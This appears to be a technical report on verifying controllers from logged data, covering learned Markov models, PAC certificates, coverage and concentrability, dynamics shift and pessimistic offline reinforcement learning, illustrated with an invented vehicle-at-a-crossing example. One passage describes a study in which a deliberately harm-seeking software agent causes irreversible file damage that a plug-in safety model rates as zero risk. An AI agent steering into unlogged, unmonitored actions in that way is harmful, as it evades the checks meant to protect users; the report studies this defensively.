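# Verified controllers built from logged data: data coverage and changes in the system after deployment

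## Learned Markov models, logging policies and the two ways a guarantee can fail

A controller is a program or a person that repeatedly observes a system and chooses what to do next. Verifying a controller means computing, from a mathematical model of the system, a bound on the probability that something bad happens while the controller runs. Traditional verification takes the probabilities in the model as exactly given, an assumption that Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) call often unrealistic in *What Are the Odds?*. Engineers commonly have a log instead, which records what happened while an older program or a human operator was in charge. From the log they can estimate the probabilities, compute a better controller, and verify it against the same estimates. But the guarantee is about how the system will behave under the new controller, and the log was recorded under the old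 one.

### Chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. The next state depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state also offers one or more actions, and each pair of a state s and an action a has its own distribution over next states, written P(s′ | s, a). P can be pictured as a table with a line for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, so a pair and its distribution together are called a *row*.

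A policy π is a rule that gives, in each state, the probability of taking each available action. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Conversely, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) point out in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that a Markov chain is an MDP with one action in every state. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in a run of the system, and the logs are a collection of traces. The *logging policy*, also called the "behaviour policy", is whatever chose the actions in the logs. The *new controller* is the policy that the engineer computes from the learned model and proposes to deploy.

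The safety question concerns a reachability probability: the probability that the system ever, or within a set number of steps, enters a given set of states. Call it V(s) when the system starts in s. It equals 1 in a bad state and 0 in a state from which no bad state is reachable, and everywhere else it is an average over what can happen next:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

### A vehicle at a crossing

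From here on, this report uses a small invented example. A vehicle approaching a crossing starts in the state "approach" and can "wait" or "go". If it waits, it crashes with probability 0.002 (another car might hit it from behind) and otherwise reaches "clear", where the episode ends safely. If it goes, it has a 0.1 probability of entering "near", a close encounter with another vehicle, and otherwise reaches "clear". In "near" it can "brake", which leads to a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise to "clear", or it can "swerve".

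The logs contain 10,000 episodes. The logging policy, say a cautious human driver, chose "go" in 2% of them, always braked in "near", and never swerved.

| State | Action | Next states, with true probabilities | Average visits in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach | wait | crash 0.002, clear 0.998 | 9,800 |
| approach | go | near 0.1, clear 0.9 | 200 |
| near | brake | crash 0.01, clear 0.99 | 20 |
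| near | swerve | unknown | 0 |

The logging policy's own crash risk is 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00198, or about 0.2%, nearly all of it from waiting. The new controller always goes, and brakes if it enters "near". Its true risk is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The new controller is therefore about half as risky, but this is hard to show from these logs.

### Estimating the probabilities by counting

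The natural estimate of a transition probability is a frequency. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the pair (s, a) occurs in the logs and N(s, a, s′) the number of times s′ came next. Then the estimate is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

A *plug-in model* is an MDP built from these frequencies and then used as if they were exact. Model-based reinforcement learning ordinarily works this way, first estimating an MDP and then computing a good policy in it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same description.

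The procedure works tolerably well for "wait". With 9,800 visits, the estimated crash probability falls between 0.15% and 0.25% in roughly seven datasets out of ten. It does not work well for "brake", which has only 20 visits. In about 82% of datasets (0.99²⁰), none of the 20 brakings leads to a crash, so the estimated crash probability after braking is exactly zero and the plug-in model gives the new controller a risk of zero. In about 17% of datasets, the logs contain exactly one crash after braking, and the plug-in risk is one crash in 200 "go" episodes, or 0.5%, which is five times the true risk. With so few visits, the method cannot return the true risk of 0.1%, although its average over many datasets would be correct.

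We can't compute a frequency for "swerve" because N(s, a) is zero. Chen and colleagues fill such a row with the uniform distribution, giving each of the S states probability 1/S, and say they do so only to keep P̂ a valid probability table. In the crossing, which has four states, that would give "swerve" a crash probability of 25%, and adding a fifth, irrelevant state would lower it to 20%. Their algorithm stops this arbitrary number from doing harm by putting the largest available penalty on any pair without data, but a plug-in model has no such penalty.

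### What a PAC guarantee says

A finite log can be unrepresentative by chance, so it cannot give the true risk both exactly and with certainty. The usual substitute is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which states that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the computed value lies within ε of the true one. Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate this with a die that may be loaded. If five throws never show a one, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 places the probability of a one between 0 and 0.55. The throws are therefore compatible with a die that shows a one half the time. Similarly, 20 brakings without a crash are compatible with a crash probability well above zero.

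The confidence 1 − δ refers to the draw of the data. A PAC statement with δ = 0.05 means that if the logging and computation were repeated many times, the result would be within ε of the truth in at least 95% of the repetitions. It does not mean that 95% of journeys will be safe. For safety, only an upper limit matters, so the goal is usually a *certificate*, which is a computed bound on a reachability probability, stated with its confidence level and assumptions. The plug-in model's estimate of zero comes with no confidence level or stated assumptions.

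### Three kinds of access, and what the engineer knows beforehand

How hard it is to get a PAC guarantee depends on how the engineer can collect data. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish three settings in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

- *Direct sampling of any pair.* The engineer may place the system in any state, take any action and observe the result, as often as desired. At the crossing this would mean starting 1,000 trials in "near" and braking in each.
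- *Runs from the start state.* Each trial begins in "approach", and the engineer chooses the actions along the way. A thousand trials with "go" yield about 100 brakings, since only one in ten reaches "near".
- *A fixed batch of logs.* The engineer takes what there is, here 20 brakings and no swerves.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an intermediate case, a "local simulator" that can restart only from states the learner has already seen. Both settings with active sampling assume that bad outcomes are tolerable during sampling. Kueffner and colleagues, for example, note that their method deliberately explores unsafe states. That would be too dangerous with a real car at a real crossing, which is one reason why logs are so attractive.

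Kueffner and colleagues explain that upper and lower bounds on the value computed from a batch of data can be correct with the stated confidence, even when the engineer knows nothing about who or what produced the data. However, the bounds may be too far apart to be useful. Making them arbitrarily close would require more batches from a logging policy that keeps trying every transition.

The engineer may also know something about the rows before looking at any data. In the "white box" case, the engineer knows all the probabilities. In the "grey box" case, the engineer knows which next states are possible after each pair, but not how likely they are. Ashok and colleagues use a weaker version, in which only the number of possible next states is known. In the "black box" case, even the possible next states are unknown. At the crossing, a grey-box engineer knows that braking in "near" can end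 in a crash, and so still treats a crash as possible after 20 brakings without one. A black-box engineer with the same 20 records has no evidence that braking there can end in a crash.

Black-box guarantees therefore usually assume a known lower limit, p_min, on every non-zero transition probability in the system. If p_min is 0.002, the smallest probability in the crossing, a successor that exists has just under a 5% chance of staying unseen through 1,497 visits, so not seeing it in that many visits is some evidence that it does not exist. At 20 brakings per 10,000 episodes, reaching that many visits would take logs about 75 times longer. Kueffner and colleagues show that without p_min or a list of successors, no finite sample can give a PAC guarantee about what *eventually* happens. Their example is the probability of ever getting heads if one coin is tossed forever. It is 1 if the chance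 of heads is above zero, however slightly, and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. The crossing does not have this problem, because an episode lasts at most two steps and a transition of tiny probability can add only a tiny risk.

The engineer also needs to know which actions are available in each state, because one action missing from the model can completely change the worst-case risk.

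### Coverage failure

Let P_log be the transition probabilities that governed the system while the logs accumulated, and P_new those that govern it once the new controller runs. The error in any row then splits into two parts:

P̂ − P_new = (P̂ − P_log) + (P_log − P_new)

In a coverage failure, the probabilities do not change after deployment, so the right-hand bracket is zero, but P̂ estimates them poorly at some pair that the new controller visits. Coverage is the extent to which the logs contain the pairs that a given policy will visit. The problem arises because a policy shapes the distribution of states it meets, and errors can build up over a long run (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). The logging driver reached "near" in 0.2% of episodes. The new controller will reach it in 10%, fifty times as often.

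Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this mismatch "distribution shift". The term can be confusing because the system itself has not changed, only where the policy takes it. The usual measure of the mismatch, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often the new controller visits a state-action pair and how often the logs do. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes that this ratio becomes infinite if the deployed policy visits any pair absent from the data, even once in a million episodes.

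The problem gets worse if the engineer lets an algorithm pick the policy with the lowest plug-in risk. If the logs contain a crash after braking, "go" looks worse than "wait" and the algorithm will nearly always keep waiting. If they contain none, "go, then brake" looks perfect and the algorithm picks it. The engineer therefore sees the new controller proposed almost only in datasets where its estimated risk is zero. In the crossing as described this does no great harm, because going really is safer. But if the true crash probability after braking were 0.05, always going would carry a risk of 0.5%, two and a half times the logging driver's. The 20 brakings would still pass without a crash in 36% of datasets, and in those the engineer would replace the logging driver with a more dangerous controller because its estimated risk was zero.

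Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, produced the same effect in a simulated file system where a software agent reads, writes and deletes files. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never took either of the two routes to irreversible damage. Even the least-visited row that met their sampling quota had 9,118 observations. The plug-in model gave the unseen hazards probability zero, and so put the risk at zero for every controller. Over 200 repetitions, a controller that deliberately sought out harm caused it every time. Under the same model, the competent agent still succeeded in 99% of episodes, so watching it would have given no warning. When the researchers instead let every row with too little data have any distribution over its possible successors, and blocked actions accordingly,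 the hostile controller did no damage. This blocked 4.2% of the state-action pairs. The same basic idea underlies confidence sets, which contain the transition probabilities that the data do not rule out. The hostile controller is an extreme case, chosen to go exactly where the logs do not, and a real replacement would usually stray less far.

### Dynamics shift

In a dynamics shift, the transition probabilities themselves change, so P_log and P_new differ at some pair that the new controller visits. Suppose that drivers on the crossing road learn that the new vehicle always goes, and stop leaving it room. Braking in "near" now ends in a crash with probability 0.03 instead of 0.01. The new controller's risk rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, worse than the logging driver's 0.2%. Ten million logged episodes would have given a very precise estimate of the old risk, but that estimate would still be wrong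 after the shift, because more visits shrink only the left-hand bracket in the equation above.

Nearly every certificate built from logs relies on the assumption that the system's dynamics do not change in response to the controller. Baheri and Wei state this assumption explicitly and call it *controller-independence*, meaning that the transition probabilities depend only on the state and action, not on which controller chose the action. The assumption is reasonable for a file system, which carries out "delete" in the same way whoever gives the command. Baheri and Wei add that it excludes environments that adapt to the agent's identity. Systems whose behaviour responds to the deployed policy are called performative, and other road users are a likely example.

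Controller-independence can also fail even if nobody reacts to the new controller. The logging driver at the crossing went in only 2% of episodes, and presumably did not pick them at random. If the driver went only when the gap in traffic was wide, and the state "approach" does not record the gap, then the estimated 0.1 chance of reaching "near" holds only for wide gaps. The new controller goes into every gap, so the transition probabilities for "go" change even though traffic behaves as before. Adding the gap to the state would turn the problem back into one of coverage, because it would then be visible that the logs lack episodes with "go" in a narrow gap.

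Logs can sometimes expose an omission of this kind. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state in their sandbox still depended on the previous state once the present state and action were given, which it should not in a true MDP. With the full state description, none of the 15 rows they could test showed such a dependence. When they deleted one recorded fact, whether the agent had obtained confirmation for a change, 4 of 7 rows did. They note that such a test can refute a choice of states but cannot certify one. The test also cannot show how drivers will treat a vehicle they have not yet met, because every record it uses was made while the logging policy was in use.

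## Measuring how well the logs cover a new controller

An engineer can check coverage before verifying anything. For every state-action pair, the check compares how often the new controller will visit the pair with how often the pair occurs in the logs.

### Occupancy

The *occupancy* of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair. If every episode has a maximum length, the simplest approach is to define occupancy separately for each step, as the probability that a run is in state s and takes action a at that step. At the crossing, the new controller has occupancy 1 at (approach, go) in step 1 and 0.1 at (near, brake) in step 2.

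For systems that run indefinitely, the usual definition adds up all steps and discounts later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a under π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to 1. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a visit at the start, so discounted occupancy can hide a controller's reliance on states it reaches late.

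### The concentrability coefficient of one policy

Let μ(s, a) be the frequency of a pair in the logs. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the single-policy concentrability coefficient C^π as the smallest number for which

d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a.

The coefficient is at least 1 because both sets of frequencies add up to 1, and it equals 1 when the new controller visits every pair with the same frequency as in the logs. Steier (2025) uses a step-by-step version in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, taking the largest ratio over all steps as well as all pairs. For the crossing, this version gives the following result.

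| Step | Pair | New controller | Logs | Ratio | Average visits in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approach, wait | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 9,800 |
| 1 | approach, go | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | near, brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | near, swerve | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The coefficient is 50, so the 10,000 logged episodes hold about as much data on the new controller as 200 episodes run with it would, namely 200 uses of "go" and about 20 brakings. Coverage in "near" is poor even though the new controller does exactly what the human driver did there, because the two behave differently one step earlier.

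The new controller never swerves, so the empty last row does not affect its coefficient. A controller that swerves would have an infinite coefficient, even with more logs from the same driver.

The coefficient also does not depend on which pairs are dangerous. A ratio of 1,000 at a pair that cannot lead to a crash would raise the coefficient to 1,000 without making it any harder to determine whether the controller is safe.

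### The maximum over all policies

The all-policy coefficient is the largest C^π of any policy. Each pair has a ratio, which is the highest occupancy any policy gives the pair divided by the pair's frequency in the logs, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the ratio with the maximum over policies in the numerator.

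At the crossing, the all-policy coefficient is infinite because the driver never swerves in the logs. If the driver had swerved in one of the 20 close encounters, the controller that goes and then brakes would have a coefficient of about 53, and the controller that goes and then swerves would have a coefficient of 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000. The all-policy coefficient would therefore be at least 1,000, even if nobody intends to deploy a controller that swerves.

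The gap tends to widen as the system grows. If a step has a million possible pairs, at least one of them makes up no more than a millionth of the logs. If some policy can reliably reach that pair, the coefficient is at least a million. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes this dependence on the size of the state space and uses single-policy coverage instead.

The single-policy coefficient is the right one for verifying one fixed controller. Searching for a controller is more demanding because the algorithm may have to evaluate many policies before reaching the final one. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) describes this problem for algorithms that adjust a penalty according to how badly the current policy violates a safety constraint. The logs may cover the final policy well but barely cover an intermediate one, in which case the algorithm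 adjusts the penalty using unreliable estimates.

### Pairs and whole episodes

Both coefficients compare single state-action pairs. Comparing whole episodes would give much larger values, as an example from Jiang and Xie (2025), *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, shows. A system has one state and two actions, and the logging policy picks between them at random. A controller that always takes the same action visits its pair twice as often as the logs do, so its coefficient is 2. But the logging policy produces the controller's sequence of 20 actions only once in about a million 20-step episodes, so the ratio for whole episodes is about a million. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) states that the pairwise coefficient is always the smaller of the two and that the difference can be exponential.

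Comparing pairs is valid only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the human driver went only into wide gaps, and "approach" does not record gap width, then the ratio of 50 at (approach, go) hides an infinite ratio for narrow gaps. No measure computed from the recorded states will show this.

### Why the coefficient has to be estimated

The engineer can estimate the denominator of the ratio by counting. The numerator is harder to estimate because it depends on where the new controller will go, and so on the unknown transition probabilities. Steier adds that his version of the coefficient can't be computed exactly because it concerns the optimal policy, which is also unknown. An engineer with a fixed controller knows the policy but still doesn't know the transition probabilities.

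At the crossing this doesn't matter, because the unknown probability, 0.1, is a factor of both 0.1 and 0.02 × 0.1 and cancels in the ratio. It cancels only because going is the only way to reach "near". If waiting also led to "near" with probability 0.01, the ratio at (near, brake) would be about 8.5 if going led there with probability 0.1, and about 4.6 if that probability were 0.05.

### Visit counts and estimated ratios

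The most direct check is a table of visit counts. The engineer simulates the new controller in the plug-in model, lists the pairs it visits, and counts the logged visits to each. For the crossing, the table has two pairs, "go" with 200 visits and "brake" with 20, so coverage of "brake" is clearly thin. However, the table contains only pairs that the model predicts. Counts also become useless when states are continuous, because no two recorded brakings have exactly the same speed and distance.

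Engineers can estimate the ratio d^π / μ without counting state-action pairs. Steier suggests training a classifier to distinguish logged pairs from pairs that the new controller visits in simulation. The ratio is high for pairs that the classifier confidently labels as simulated.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid the simulation by starting from the ratio at the first step and repeatedly carrying it forward along logged transitions. Applied to the crossing, the method gives each of the 200 logged "go" steps weight 50. About 20 of them lead to "near", and carrying their weight there gives the correct occupancy of 20 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.1. In the exact version of the method, each repetition multiplies the distance to the true ratio, measured as relative entropy, by at most γ. The method cannot carry a ratio to a state that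 no record reached, and if the new controller visits pairs outside the data, even unlimited logs would not determine the full ratio.

The *effective sample size* condenses the estimated ratios into one number. If record i has ratio wᵢ, it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In step 1 of the crossing, 200 records have ratio 50 and the other 9,800 have ratio 0, which gives an ESS of 200. In step 2, the ESS depends on whether finished episodes stay in the data. If they do, the roughly 9,960 that ended in "clear" have a ratio of about 0.9 and the ESS is about 1,720, even though the only risky decision in this step has 20 records. If they drop out, the ESS is 20. An average over a whole step can easily hide a decision with few records, and in safety problems that decision is often the dangerous one.

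### Measures based on features

In large state spaces, engineers often describe each state-action pair by a list of numbers, its *features*, such as speed, distance and braking force. Data on braking at 30 and 50 km/h can then support a prediction for 40 km/h. Coverage depends on whether the logs vary enough in the feature directions that matter to the new controller.

A *leverage score* measures how well the logs cover a single state-action pair. If x is the pair's feature vector and the rows of the matrix X are the logged feature vectors, the score is xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. If every pair has its own feature, the score reduces to 1 / (N(s, a) + λ), which is about 0.05 for the 20 brakings. Steier's procedure scores the logged records, which shows which of them are unusual within the logs. To measure coverage, the engineer has to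 score the pairs that the new controller will visit.

The *relative condition number* measures how well the logs cover the new controller as a whole. It is the largest ratio, over all directions v in feature space, between the average of (v · x)² over the new controller's occupancy and the same average over the logs. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, it equals the concentrability coefficient.

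The relative condition number can mislead when the features are poorly chosen. Suppose the engineer uses one feature for "any manoeuvre in near", so that braking and swerving look alike. The relative condition number of the controller that goes and then swerves falls from infinity to 50, although the logs contain no swerves. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that swerving works like braking. Generalising from features is risky even with a finite coefficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in large state spaces, bounded concentrability and a function class that contains the true value function are not enough for efficient learning.

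Another approach is to train several models on the same logs and measure how much they disagree. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a choice between two options, only one of which appeared in the logs. The disagreement was about ten times larger for the missing option. High disagreement is a useful warning of poor coverage, but low disagreement is weaker evidence of good coverage, because models with the same design and data can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

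Steier combines several of these measures into a test. A controller passes if, at every step, the ESS is at least 200, the 99th percentile of the ratios is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. Steier calls these thresholds practical defaults and lists coverage estimates with proper confidence intervals as an open problem. The new controller at the crossing should fail because 2% of the ratios in step 1 are 50, which puts their 99th percentile above 30. But the procedure first clips the ratios at a maximum the user chooses. If the user chooses 30 and finished episodes stay in the data, the controller meets all three thresholds with 20 recorded brakings.

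Steier also suggests a rule of thumb for the estimated coefficient itself: below 30 is adequate, 30 to 100 calls for caution, and above 100 the engineer should not deploy an improved policy. The rule ignores the size of the logs, so a coefficient of 50 calls for caution whether they contain 10,000 episodes with 20 brakings or 10 million episodes with 20,000.

### Checking coverage with the learned model

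A visit table and Steier's classifier both need a prediction of where the new controller will go. That prediction comes from a model learned from the logs, so the check relies on the same logs it is supposed to assess. If the model wrongly predicts that the controller never visits the badly covered states, the check passes.

Suppose the crossing has one more hazard. When a vehicle goes, it stalls in the middle of the crossing with probability 0.005, and half of all stalls end in a crash. The new controller's true risk is then 0.35%, of which 0.25% comes from stalling. The logging driver went only about 200 times, so the logs contain one stall on average, and in about 37% of datasets they contain none. The plug-in model built from a dataset with no stalls gives stalling a probability of zero, so the simulated controller never stalls and the visit table has no line for it. The true ratio at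 the stalled state is 50, like the others, but it can't be seen in the data. Steier recommends fitting the helper models on one part of the logs and evaluating them on another. This corrects for overfitting, but it can't reveal a state that is missing from the logs, because neither part contains it.

The engineer can avoid part of the circularity by asking how likely the new controller is to leave the well-covered part of the system, since answering this requires only rows with plenty of data. Van der Laan and Kallus define a *coverage-stopped occupancy*, which follows the policy until it first reaches an uncovered pair and counts nothing after that. Its total indicates how much of the policy's behaviour the data support. If rewards are never negative, it also gives a lower bound on the policy's value. With a reward of 1 for each safely finished episode, this is a lower bound on the probability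 of finishing safely. For the controller that goes and then swerves, 90% of episodes finish safely without reaching an uncovered pair, so its risk is at most 10%, regardless of the effect of swerving.

*Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) uses a more gradual version, which caps the ratios at every step and discards the excess. With a cap of 10 on the action ratio, "go" has a weight of at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which leaves out 80% of the new controller's behaviour. The capped occupancy never exceeds the true one, so capping cannot overstate coverage.

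Neither version would catch the stall, because the stall is an outcome missing from the row for (approach, go), and that pair might well pass as covered. The engineer has to allow for unseen outcomes separately. An outcome with probability 1.5% has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 200 tries, so after 200 uses of "go" the engineer cannot rule out unseen outcomes with a total probability of up to about 1.5%. If the engineer knows which next states are possible, the visit table would show the gap by listing "stalled" with a count of zero.

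### Whether to proceed, restrict the controller or collect data

The engineer chooses an acceptable risk and the number of visits below which a pair counts as uncovered. Sample-size theorems specify how that number depends on the risk to be guaranteed. The engineer then computes the probability that the new controller ever takes an uncovered pair and adds the allowance for unseen outcomes. If the total is well below the acceptable risk, verification can proceed, with every uncovered pair treated as a crash.

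If the total is too high, the engineer should restrict the controller to the covered pairs, provided it can do its job without the others. If its advantage depends on the uncovered pairs, the engineer should collect more data on them and keep using the logging policy in the meantime.

Suppose the acceptable risk at the crossing is the human driver's 0.2% and each pair needs 100 visits in the logs. The new controller reaches the uncovered pair (near, brake) in 10% of episodes, so the engineer cannot deploy it. If it chose "go" in only 10% of episodes, its coefficient would fall from 50 to 5, but the logs would still contain only 20 brakings, and its risk, counting "near" as a crash, would be about 1.2%. Only a controller that always waits stays within the limit, and it has none of the new controller's advantage. The engineer therefore needs more data. About 1,000 more episodes with "go" would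 bring the number of brakings above 100.

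## How much coverage is enough, and when no method can succeed

The new controller at the crossing needs more brakings in the logs, but how many more depends on what the engineer wants to claim about the controller. Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to compute good policies from a fixed batch of logs. Researchers have proved how quickly errors shrink as the logs grow, and have found cases in which no method can succeed.

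### Covering every policy

For years, the guarantees in this field assumed a finite all-policy coefficient, meaning that the logs contain a fair amount of everything that any policy could do. Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári helped establish this assumption in the 2000s, and Rashidinejad and colleagues cite papers that use it from 2007 to 2020. A common variant requires a minimum frequency for every state-action pair. The logs from the driver at the crossing fail both versions because the driver never swerves.

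A plug-in method needs an assumption this strong. Suppose one state has 11 actions. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The logs contain 1,000 uses of the best action and one use of each of the others. With probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, at least one of the ten rare actions gave 1 in the logs. The plug-in method then picks one of those actions and gets an average reward of 1/4 instead of 1/2, although the best action makes up 99% of the logs and has a coefficient of about 1.01.

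The example follows one by Rashidinejad and colleagues. They also prove more generally that, for any log of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action has a coefficient of at most 1.1 and the plug-in choice still loses nearly 0.3 on average.

### Pessimism

*Pessimism* means subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer records. For a single state with A actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

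b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of records of action a and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With δ = 0.05, the penalty in the example is about 0.055 for the best action, which leaves it with a score of 0.445. The penalty for an action with one record is about 1.74, so even a lucky record leaves it with a score of −0.74. The pessimistic method picks the right action.

The proof that this works takes one line. Let r(a) be the true average reward of action a and r̂(a) its estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within b(a) of the truth. Let â be the action with the highest penalised score and a any other action. Then

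r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a).

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because â has the highest penalised score. The loss relative to a is therefore at most 2b(a), which depends only on the number of records for a. Without penalties, the same argument bounds the loss by b(a) + b(â). Since â could be any action, including one with a single record, that bound is guaranteed to be small only if the logs cover every action.

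In an MDP, the pessimistic algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at every pair:

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) − b(s, a), with V̂(s) = maxₐ Q̂(s, a).

If the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, V̂ never exceeds the true value of the computed policy π̂. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for discounted problems. For episodes with H steps, the corresponding bound on the loss relative to any policy π is

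J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · (average sum of penalties in an episode run with π),

where J is the average total reward. The average covers only pairs that π visits, so coverage of π̂ does not enter into it. Because π can be any policy, the algorithm does almost as well as the best policy that the logs cover, and it does not have to know which one that is. The coverage can even have small holes. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that π may spend a little of its time at uncovered pairs, which adds to the loss in proportion.

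At the crossing, pessimism means adding the penalty to the estimated risk. The penalty formula is the same, with δ = 0.05 and A = 4 for the four state-action pairs, and "swerve" counts as a certain crash. If the logs contain the average number of visits and no crash after braking, the upper limits on risk are about 1.8% for always waiting, 15% for going and braking, and 21% for going and swerving. The pessimistic algorithm therefore waits. This raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points if braking is as safe as in the original example, but it prevents a bad choice if braking is dangerous and the 20 records happen to include no crash.

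### The number of episodes

The loss bound also gives the sample size. With K logged episodes and a coefficient of C, a pair that π visits with probability d(s) at some step has about K · d(s) / C records or more. Its penalty is roughly H√(C / (K d(s))), because the reward still to come can be as large as H. Averaging over the S states at that step gives

H √(C/K) Σₛ √d(s) ≤ H √(SC/K).

Over H steps, the total is about H²√(SC/K), and setting this equal to the tolerated loss ε gives K ≈ H⁴SC/ε² episodes.

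This can be reduced by a factor of H. The penalty above assumes that the value of the next state varies as much as it possibly can at every step. But the variances along an episode add up to at most about H², not H² for each step. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base the penalty on the estimated variance and prove that about

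K ≈ H³SC/ε²

episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Since each episode has H transitions, this is H⁴SC/ε² transitions. Earlier algorithms either needed more data or reached this rate only with very large logs, of at least about H⁶SC transitions. In discounted problems, the improvement over Rashidinejad and colleagues is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

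Doubling the coefficient C doubles the amount of logged data required, and halving the error ε quadruples it. Steier gives SAH³/ε² episodes for a learner that can explore freely, so in offline learning C replaces the number of actions A.

The formula is a poor guide to how many episodes the engineer at the crossing should collect. With H = 2, S = 4, C = 50 and ε = 0.001, it gives 1.6 billion episodes, and the constant in the proof by Li and colleagues multiplies this by at least 204,800. But about 400 brakings, or 200,000 logged episodes, would be enough to estimate the new controller's risk to within 0.1 percentage points. The formula gives a much larger number because the theorem has to hold for the worst system of that size. At the crossing, crashes after braking are rare, so their frequency varies little between datasets. Li and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the actual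 variances, which is more useful in such cases.

In their experiment, a gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The pessimistic algorithm beat the plug-in method at every sample size, with the largest margin when data were scarce, and its loss fell almost exactly as 1/√N. This supports the predicted rate, but the researchers set the penalty constant to 0.05, whereas their proof needs about 16, so the guarantee does not cover the penalties they used. They also spread the samples over all state-action pairs, so the experiment tests scarce data but not a logging policy that avoids some actions.

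Because the rate is proportional to S, the total data can be too small to estimate the full table of transition probabilities, which has S²A entries. Li and colleagues note that the algorithm can return a good policy even when the estimated model is "completely off". An engineer therefore can't take a good policy as evidence that the model behind it is accurate enough to verify a different controller.

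The algorithm doesn't need to know the coefficient, but without it the engineer can't tell in advance whether the logs are large enough. Li and colleagues show that it can't always be determined from the logs. In their example, the logging policy takes a certain action about once in K episodes. The coefficient is K if that action is the best one and close to 1 otherwise. About 37% of datasets don't contain the action, so they can't be used to tell which case holds.

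### Two systems that produce the same logs

The same idea gives a general proof of impossibility. Suppose systems A and B are identical to the crossing except in the missing row, where swerving always leads to "clear" in A and to a crash in B. The logging driver never swerves, so every possible set of logs has the same probability in A as in B. Any method computes its answer from the logs, so the distribution of its answers is also the same in both systems.

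The controller that goes and then swerves has a risk of 0 in A and 10% in B. A valid upper bound at 95% confidence must be at least 10% in at least 95% of the datasets from B, and therefore equally often in A. Any single estimate of the risk will be wrong by at least 5 percentage points in one of the two systems. These limits hold for any number of episodes, so more logs from the same driver don't help.

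In general, if a controller reaches unlogged pairs with probability q, the data alone cannot narrow its risk to a range smaller than q. The same argument applies to most datasets when a pair is possible but very rare in the logs. If the driver swerved once in 100,000 episodes on average, the engineer would need about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one swerve.

If the logs contain no swerving, the engineer needs information from outside them, such as track tests, vehicle physics, or an assumption that swerving resembles some manoeuvre the logs contain.

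### When the state space is too large

In driving, hardly any state occurs twice, so a sample size proportional to the number of states S is useless. Researchers usually replace the table of values with a set F of candidate value functions, such as all weighted sums of a few features. They hope the required data will then depend on the size of F rather than on S.

F has to satisfy some conditions. It is *realizable* if it contains the function the algorithm is looking for, usually the optimal value function Q\*, which gives the best achievable total reward after each state-action pair. A stronger condition concerns the backup, the calculation that estimates a pair's value from the reward and the value of the next state:

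(T f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ f(s′, a′).

F is *Bellman complete* if T f is in F for every f in F. The algorithm needs this property because it doesn't have the true values and must fit each step to a backup of its own slightly wrong estimate for the next step.

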